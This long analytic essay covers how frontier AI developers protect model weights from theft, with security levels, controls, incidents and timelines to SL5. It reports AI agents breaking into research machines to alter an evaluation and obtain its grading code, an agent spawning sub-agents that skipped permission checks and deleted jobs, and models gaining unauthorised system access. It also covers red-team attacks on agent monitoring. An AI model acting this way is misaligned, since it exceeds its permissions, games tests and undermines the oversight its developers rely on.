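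Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, reports that sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of unknown flaws are still out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It can't see inside Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so this is an informed opinion, and Anthropic has an interest in holding it because its own security falls short. Nothing Google has published contradicts it, but Google says only that its security may exceed some modest minimums.

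The stated scope of the protections hardly changed between May 2025 and August 2026, though the models improved a great deal. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. A state has more reason to steal that model than Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic first introduced the protections.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, and so do the attackers who use them. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or distil, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The first reason is relevant to the dispute over cloud staff, because Anthropic is conceding that some of its suppliers are less secure than others.

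### Controls that the report names

Earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy listed the controls that each level required. The February report calls those lists "overly rigid," and the current policy relies more on broad goals. This makes the company's security harder for outsiders to check, as with Google's framework.

The February report does name ten of the controls in use. They include the egress limits, two-person approval, software allowlist, hardware keys and device checks described in earlier sections. The other five are:

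| Control | What it does to a thief |
|---|---|
| Limits on cloud storage | Stops the thief from saving weights to an account outside Anthropic's control |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Makes a stolen session expire quickly |
| Separated networks | Makes it harder to get from a less sensitive system to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Raises an alarm about unusual activity |
| Rules on where requests come from | Makes a stolen token useless on the thief's own computer |

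The last control is consistent with zero-trust access, even though it depends on the network a request comes from. Google's rule is only that being on the right network isn't enough to earn trust. Anthropic uses the network check in addition to the others, so an attacker has one more test to pass.

Several of these controls work better together. With an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would get 0.2% of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples before having to log in again, compared with about 22% at 1 gigabit per second. These figures are correct only if the transfer stops when the session expires, and a program that the thief has already started may keep copying.

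Outsiders can't tell how well the ten controls work. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls again but blacks out caveats on six of them, without showing which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but readers can't tell whether a caveat concerns a few old laptops or the main route to the weights.

### Anthropic's push in 2026

Anthropic strengthened its security considerably in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its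 old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The company cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief could send data out only through routes that someone had deliberately opened. It also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

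That last change is the central idea of BeyondProd, which Google published in 2019. Anthropic evidently hadn't applied it everywhere when it introduced its Level 3 protections in 2025, so those protections left out an important part of production lockdown. The effort also retired old configurations and shared services. A young company may have fewer of these than Google, but retiring them can still take its engineers months.

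These measures make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal than they were in 2025, but don't show that the company has reached SL3. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts lost access or how many still have it, so outsiders can't compare those numbers with RAND's limits for SL3.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's published controls for unreleased weights are sensible, and so are the changes it promised after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But outsiders can't tell from a list of controls which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. Anthropic says in its reports which attackers it expects to stop.

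Anthropic also publishes unusually full accounts of its own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that no rival has released anything comparable about its safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in some detail, so the criticism is too harsh on OpenAI if it includes security incidents. That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for details that it used in its research. The criticism is fairer if it means regular reporting, since Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every few months whether or not something has gone badly wrong.

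The public evidence for OpenAI's rating is therefore weaker than the evidence for Anthropic's. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it isn't prepared for an attack by a determined state. The case against OpenAI depends more on unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement and what happened in its research clusters in July.

OpenAI has also used release decisions to reduce risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the version of Mythos that it offers only to selected users. Holding back a model does not protect it from theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends.

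An internal model is easier to guard in one respect. Only the company's staff use it, so its limit on outbound data can be far lower than a popular chatbot's. But its weights are often on research machines, where the lockdown used in production is weakest.

### Contractors with a key to Anthropic's models

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were misusing its models. According to The Next Web and ai.rud.is, Anthropic found that a few people at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets a program send questions to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same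 day. It reports that nobody took weights or customer data, or got into its core networks.

The contractors could ask Mythos Preview questions but could not download its weights, because an API key lets its holder use a model but not copy it. Keeping users away from the raw weights file, as RAND recommends, helped here.

But the access control in front of the model was poor, since the key apparently worked for people who were not supposed to have it. Google's BeyondCorp tries to prevent this by checking the person and the device at every request. Anthropic also learned of the misuse from an outsider, as Google did with Linwei Ding and Microsoft did with its stolen signing key. A state that had found the same flaw would have tried to keep it secret, and could have used the model for hacking or distillation in the meantime.

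The contractors were among about 50,000 people who used Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, where workers talk to a model and rate its answers. Anthropic left the vetting to the companies that employed them, and concluded that many of these companies had inadequate checks. It wrote that, before April, someone seeking biological weapons could probably have got a job at one of them. Someone working for a state could presumably have done the same. If one worker in 10,000 had been working for a state, there would have been five on the platforms. None would have had access to the weights, but they could have looked for flaws from the inside.

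Anthropic found a separate problem on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logs that would have recorded what the filters caught. A later review of the conversations found no clear misuse, but Anthropic concluded that there was a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us." The same doubt should apply to its controls on weights, because a company can list a control in good faith without knowing that it is off.

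### Agents on the research computers

On 19 July 2026, according to OpenAI, five of its own AI agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and obtained private code that OpenAI used to grade it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in the November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*. Nobody has reported that the agents took any weights.

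This incident is more worrying for weight security than the one at Anthropic, because the agents could run commands on machines inside the company, while the contractors could only ask questions. Research machines may hold unreleased weights in memory, so an attacker who can run commands on them may need few further steps to steal the weights. Login checks wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agents were already working inside the company. A state that took control of an agent with the same access might not need to trick a researcher or steal a hardware key.

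But reaching a small file of grading code is much easier than stealing a model's weights. The weights may have been on different machines or behind a stronger barrier, and an egress limit could still have slowed their theft. The public account doesn't show how close the agents came to the weights.

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor the further agents, so staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent deleted them by mistake but has no record to confirm this. If an agent had copied files instead, it would have left no such sign, though the network's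 alarms might have detected a large transfer.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight protection among the company's defences against misbehaviour by its own models, along with sandboxes and code review. By the end of August, the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It had also used its models to look for weaknesses in their own sandboxes.

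### Who can check these claims

Outsiders already find flaws in the companies' products. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that someone did this in September as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes reward people for reporting flaws before criminals find them. But bug hunters usually start from the public side of a product and aren't allowed to bribe engineers or break into data centres, so the absence of a reported weight theft is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

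Politicians can't easily check the answers they demand from AI developers. After OpenAI disclosed its July break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Office of Rep. Casar later published a follow-up letter to Anthropic, complaining that the company hadn't fully answered whether those were the only cases or whether anyone had warned it beforehand. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly criticises Anthropic for noticing none of the three until it went back and looked.

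Anthropic's scaling policy has rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the part of the February report about AI automating research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz argues that the Trust should at least request one next time.

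Reviewers with inside access can find weaknesses that outside readers can't. In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. The February report described the same system, but a reader could not have found those weaknesses from the description.

Both companies gave outsiders more access in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they write but can't veto it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

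Most of these groups specialise in how AI models behave and what happens inside them, so they are well placed to check whether agents can escape a sandbox or avoid monitoring. Testing whether an intelligence agency could steal the weights requires different skills, including breaking into networks and tampering with hardware, and permission to use them. The embedded assessors will help with weight security only if their agreements let them examine it, and they would probably need to bring in other specialists.

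Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The companies will probably train several stronger models in the year or more before the first required audit. If the auditors only check that Anthropic does what it promises, it could pass while remaining open to theft by a nation-state, because it has never promised to prevent that.

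## Whether a decade of work can be done in a few years

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly reached SL3, but only the levels above SL3 are designed to stop state attackers. How long it will take to reach those levels depends partly on whether the things that slowed Google's rebuild also slow a younger company.

### Where Google's years went

Google has published more about the timing of BeyondCorp, its zero-trust system for staff, than about any other part of the rebuild. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the project to 2010. Google was still moving staff to it seven years later, according to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017). In 2019 Tishbi and colleagues wrote that it had taken "several years just to get most of the basics in place."

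Google began by putting a certificate on every company computer and having its office networks check the certificate before letting the computer connect. The check used 802.1x, a published standard, but Google still needed a system for issuing certificates, software to install them on each operating system, new settings on its network switches, and a server to decide which network each computer should join. This took years, even with teams working on the parts in parallel.

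Several more years passed before that server could use Google's inventory of devices. Google had to build a service that turned scattered records into one trustworthy list (SiliconANGLE, 2018) and then clean up the data.

Google also had to get computers off the old network, which gave them too much access. It set up a new network where computers could reach company servers only through gateways that checked each connection. Before moving a computer, Google ran a simulator on it that recorded any traffic the new network would block. If the move wouldn't disrupt the computer's normal work, an automatic process moved it. Once most web applications were behind the access proxy, this process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year.

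The other computers took longer because of the software on them. Some staff kept files on shared network drives that lacked strong encryption, so Google moved the files to local disks with a cloud backup. Some design programs depended so heavily on shared drives that they needed special solutions. Other programs had to contact a licence server in a way the proxy couldn't handle, and Google built an encrypted tunnel for the worst of these. It also opened temporary gaps for essential services, but only when there was a concrete plan to close them.

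Some of the delay was deliberate. Staff with urgent work could postpone their move, and Google waited to move critical business work until it had a record of success. A company that feared an imminent theft could accept more disruption and go faster.

Google hasn't said how much of the time it spent on invention. Tishbi and colleagues call the project "uncharted territory," and another company can skip designing the proxy and the rules for device trust. But the certificates took years even though the standard already existed, and another company would still have to find out which old programs will break. Much of the decade was probably spent changing a large company without stopping its work.

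The fast year is also less reassuring for model weights than it sounds. If a company with 3,000 laptops moved half of the remaining ones each year, nearly 190, or about 6%, would still be on the old network after four years. Many would probably belong to people who use unusual software, such as the researchers who can access the weights.

### What shortens the job

A developer can now buy much of what Google had to build. Google sells a version of its own system for $6 per user per month and says customers can deploy it "in days rather than months," according to Communications Today. For 5,000 staff, that is $360,000 a year. The deployment time is a sales claim, and it covers switching the product on, not repairing old programs. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, had hardware keys, device checks and a build pipeline based on an open standard by May 2025.

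A small company with few old systems can also change faster. Most teams in Anthropic's 2026 security push finished their part within a few months. Google took years to make similar changes, though it had far more systems to change.

Money is a smaller obstacle for frontier AI developers than for most companies. Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion bill would be about 11% of what Anthropic already owes its three main cloud suppliers.

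Developers can hire people who have done this before. In 2022 Anthropic's security team was two people working part time, one of whom describes its growth in a talk (Ladish, 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). By February 2024 the team had a few dozen staff under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google. Contributors to the 2026 draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues include former security chiefs from Google and Google Cloud, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Google's veterans know which early ideas failed, such as the four levels of device trust that confused employees, and can help a new employer avoid them.

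AI could save the most time, because it can find flaws and rewrite old software, work that Google's engineers had to do mostly by hand in 2010. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that most servers run. Models have become much better at hacking since then, and a developer can use the same skill to find flaws in its own code. Nevo wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to expand its work on software that automatically rewrites insecure programs and on tools that prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

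### What lengthens it

A fast-growing developer has to vet many new people while it changes how they work. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for this. Many technical staff at AI companies also aren't US citizens, so a company that limited sensitive work to citizens would lose people it can't replace.

Frontier AI developers are taking on new data centres faster than Google had to. Anthropic announced or began four large supply agreements between April and July 2026. Each supplier has its own buildings and staff, and often its own chips, so the security team has to repeat part of its work each time. Some protections, such as shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment, are much easier to add during construction, so a data centre finished without them in 2027 may never be suitable for the most sensitive models.

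Researchers need to try ideas quickly, often by running a few lines of code, checking the result and revising the code. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this on the machines that hold the most sensitive weights. Thiergart also warns that separating researchers as strictly as intelligence agencies do would have "prohibitive productivity costs."

There is also more code to check. Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30% of their code, as Nevo notes, and the share has risen since. If AI helps engineers submit three times as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can give each change only a third as much attention.

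Attackers can use AI too, and they can often adopt it sooner than defenders. Nevo points out that an attacker can try a new tool immediately, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval and install it on systems that can't be allowed to fail. If a tool finds a flaw and the fix takes two weeks to test, the attacker has two weeks to exploit it. Frontier developers have one advantage, because they can check their own software for flaws with their newest model before outsiders have access to that model, though they lose this advantage if a state steals it.

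### A schedule for a developer starting in January 2027

The sorting below is a judgement. It assumes that the budget is ample, management fully backs the work, and all three kinds of work start at once.

| Time needed | Work | Why it takes that long |
|---|---|---|
| Months (done by the end of 2027) | Hardware keys with no weaker fallback; device checks; a list of all copies of the weights; fewer people with access; two-person approval; outgoing traffic blocked by default | Products exist, and the company can change most settings itself. Anthropic made several of these changes in one spring |
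| One to two years (done by the end of 2028) | A restricted interface for researchers; reviewed software only on serving clusters; egress limits enforced by hardware; thorough vetting; a small isolated site for running a finished model | The company has to rewrite tools that people use every day, deal with exceptions, and vet staff it has already hired |
| Three years or more (2030 or later) | Data centres built to the standards of intelligence agencies; AI chips that resist tampering; an isolated network large enough to train frontier models | Builders and chipmakers need the requirements before they finish their designs, and some of the technology doesn't exist yet |

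Anthropic already has much of the first row in place, although removing the last exceptions can take a developer a long time. The restricted interface belongs in the second row because programming it is easier than moving researchers onto it. If 500 researchers have tools that read the weights file directly, the company has to replace those tools without stopping the research, much as Google had to replace its shared drives.

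The slowest work, such as developing new chips, has to start early. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and install. A developer that gives a chipmaker its security requirements in January 2027 would have working machines in 2030. If it waits until a dangerous model appears in 2029, it would have them in 2032.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues begin with the third row. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. Their first draft, from March 2026, contains 43 controls adapted from the US government's main catalogue of security measures. It covers only work that companies must plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and trusted staff, and later versions are supposed to add the rest. The task force wants developers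 to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it working within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" on that network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave it. Researchers and AI agents can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. The rooms follow US intelligence standards, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and almost no windows. Wireless devices are forbidden, and two people with the highest level of vetting must always be present.

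This would protect only some frontier models, because the public can't reach any part of the isolated network. RAND likewise judged in 2024 that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user to be a company close to automating its AI research. At that point, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from customers. If they are right, isolation will cost less than it would today. A company that still needs to sell its best model would have to choose between that revenue and SL5.

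Isolation would also complicate training for developers whose computing power is spread over many locations. Enclaves in different buildings can't be linked by a network, so developers have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites may then be impossible, or at least require very different methods. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, exchange their results by drive once a day.

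A weakness of the six-month switch is that the company has to decide on it at least six months before finishing the first model that needs SL5, when it may not know how capable that model will be. It can't decide later because the weights need protection as soon as training ends. Six months would also be quick compared with Google's rebuild, though an AI developer would have fewer people and machines to move.

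Vetting staff creates a new target for attackers. Employees would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form, which covers debts and foreign contacts, among other things. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million of the government's personnel records, containing the kind of detail a spy needs to blackmail someone. A developer that collects such files has to guard them almost as carefully as the weights.

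More time and money may not solve some of the remaining problems. Thiergart and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with, and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. They also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time, whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a state attacker, or whether a private company can vet people well enough.

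### Comparing the estimates

Four published estimates give a rough idea of how long SL5 would take:

- In 2024 RAND wrote that the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take "e.g., five years" to develop and deploy. That meant 2029 if the work had started then, and means the end of 2031 if it starts now.
- In May 2025 Thiergart wanted developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, and thought the main infrastructure work had to happen in one to two.
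- Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, which would end in late 2028 or 2029 if it began now.
- Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch SL5 on. The latest date this allows is the middle of 2030.

These estimates disagree less than they seem to, because RAND's five years include putting the measures into use, while the shorter estimates cover only getting the tools ready. Nevo's estimate also assumes that the White House coordinates several agencies. The estimates aren't independent, since Nevo led RAND's study and the task force took its goal from that study. They are also mostly targets, and none is based on the record of a similar project.

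The developers' progress so far suggests that the targets are optimistic. In February 2024 Ladish guessed most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The December 2026 reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. These are informal judgements by different people, but they suggest that developers gained about one level at most in nearly three years, and the higher levels are harder.

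On this evidence, a developer could plausibly protect a few internal models with many SL4 measures by 2029. Reaching SL5 by then looks unlikely unless governments get involved soon.

### Will companies accept the cost?

In an online discussion of RAND's security levels, a former security professional predicted that companies would reject isolated networks and strict rules for suppliers, adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. The commenter had often told organisations what their chosen level of assurance required, and they had typically responded this way.

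The sceptic also doubted that even RAND's full list would protect a constantly used file from a state's top-priority operation for two years. The other side wanted an 80% to 90% chance that such an operation would fail over that period, which allows the attacker a roughly 5% to 11% chance of success each year.

The SL5 draft already contains the kind of substitutes the sceptic had in mind. Private vetting replaces government clearances, developers apply only part of the intelligence community's standard for buildings, and a company's own security chief certifies the result. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, but a company under pressure could adopt the substitutes and ignore the caveats.

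Supporters of SL5 can reply that the draft avoids some demands that would make companies refuse. Engineers wouldn't have to move to a remote data centre, because the isolated network can extend to secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. Companies also sometimes accept major disruption, as OpenAI did when it paused research workloads after the Hugging Face break-in. But that break-in was a public embarrassment, and a secret theft would put no such pressure on a company.

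Ladish argues that securing weights is one of the more tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science. That seems right for most of the work, though tampered training data, which is still an unsolved problem, is an exception. Thiergart adds that even partial success is valuable because it makes attacks require more resources. Even the strongest states can run only a few top-priority operations at a time, so a developer benefits if stealing its weights requires one of them.

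The sceptic is probably too pessimistic about what is technically possible but right about what companies will do voluntarily. Ladish largely agrees about the companies. He thinks they have enough reason to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but he expects SL5 to cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

### Why a company acting alone may spend too little

A theft harms people who have no say in the developer's security budget. Suppose losing a model would cost its developer $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion, and better security would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The improvement is worth $2 billion to the company and $10 billion to society as a whole. If it costs $5 billion, the company has no financial reason to pay for it, even though society would gain. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future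 war, which doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

Competition makes this worse. If two developers each have $30 billion to spend and one spends a third of it on security, it has $20 billion left for everything else, while its rival still has nearly $30 billion. A rule that applied to both would remove this disadvantage. The rule wouldn't bind developers abroad, but it would make catching up by stealing weights harder for them.

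Governments could also provide help that companies can't buy. Nevo wants US agencies to share anti-tamper technology they have kept to themselves, warn developers about specific threats and help screen staff, as nuclear regulation already allows. With government cooperation, developers might also get NSA-certified encryption equipment, which Thiergart and colleagues consider to be of a higher standard than commercial equipment. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a high level of security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

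Nevo proposes that the government own the largest secure data centres and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. The government would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These sites could also take in models that developers discover to be dangerous only after training. Taking in such models is probably the most useful early step, because it doesn't have to wait for a full-scale data centre. The developer would still be responsible for protecting a model until it arrived.

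Government involvement does not guarantee security. According to Ladish, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans. They broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. A frontier developer with several cloud companies, four families of chips and a growing number of data centres gives a state many similar places to start an attack.
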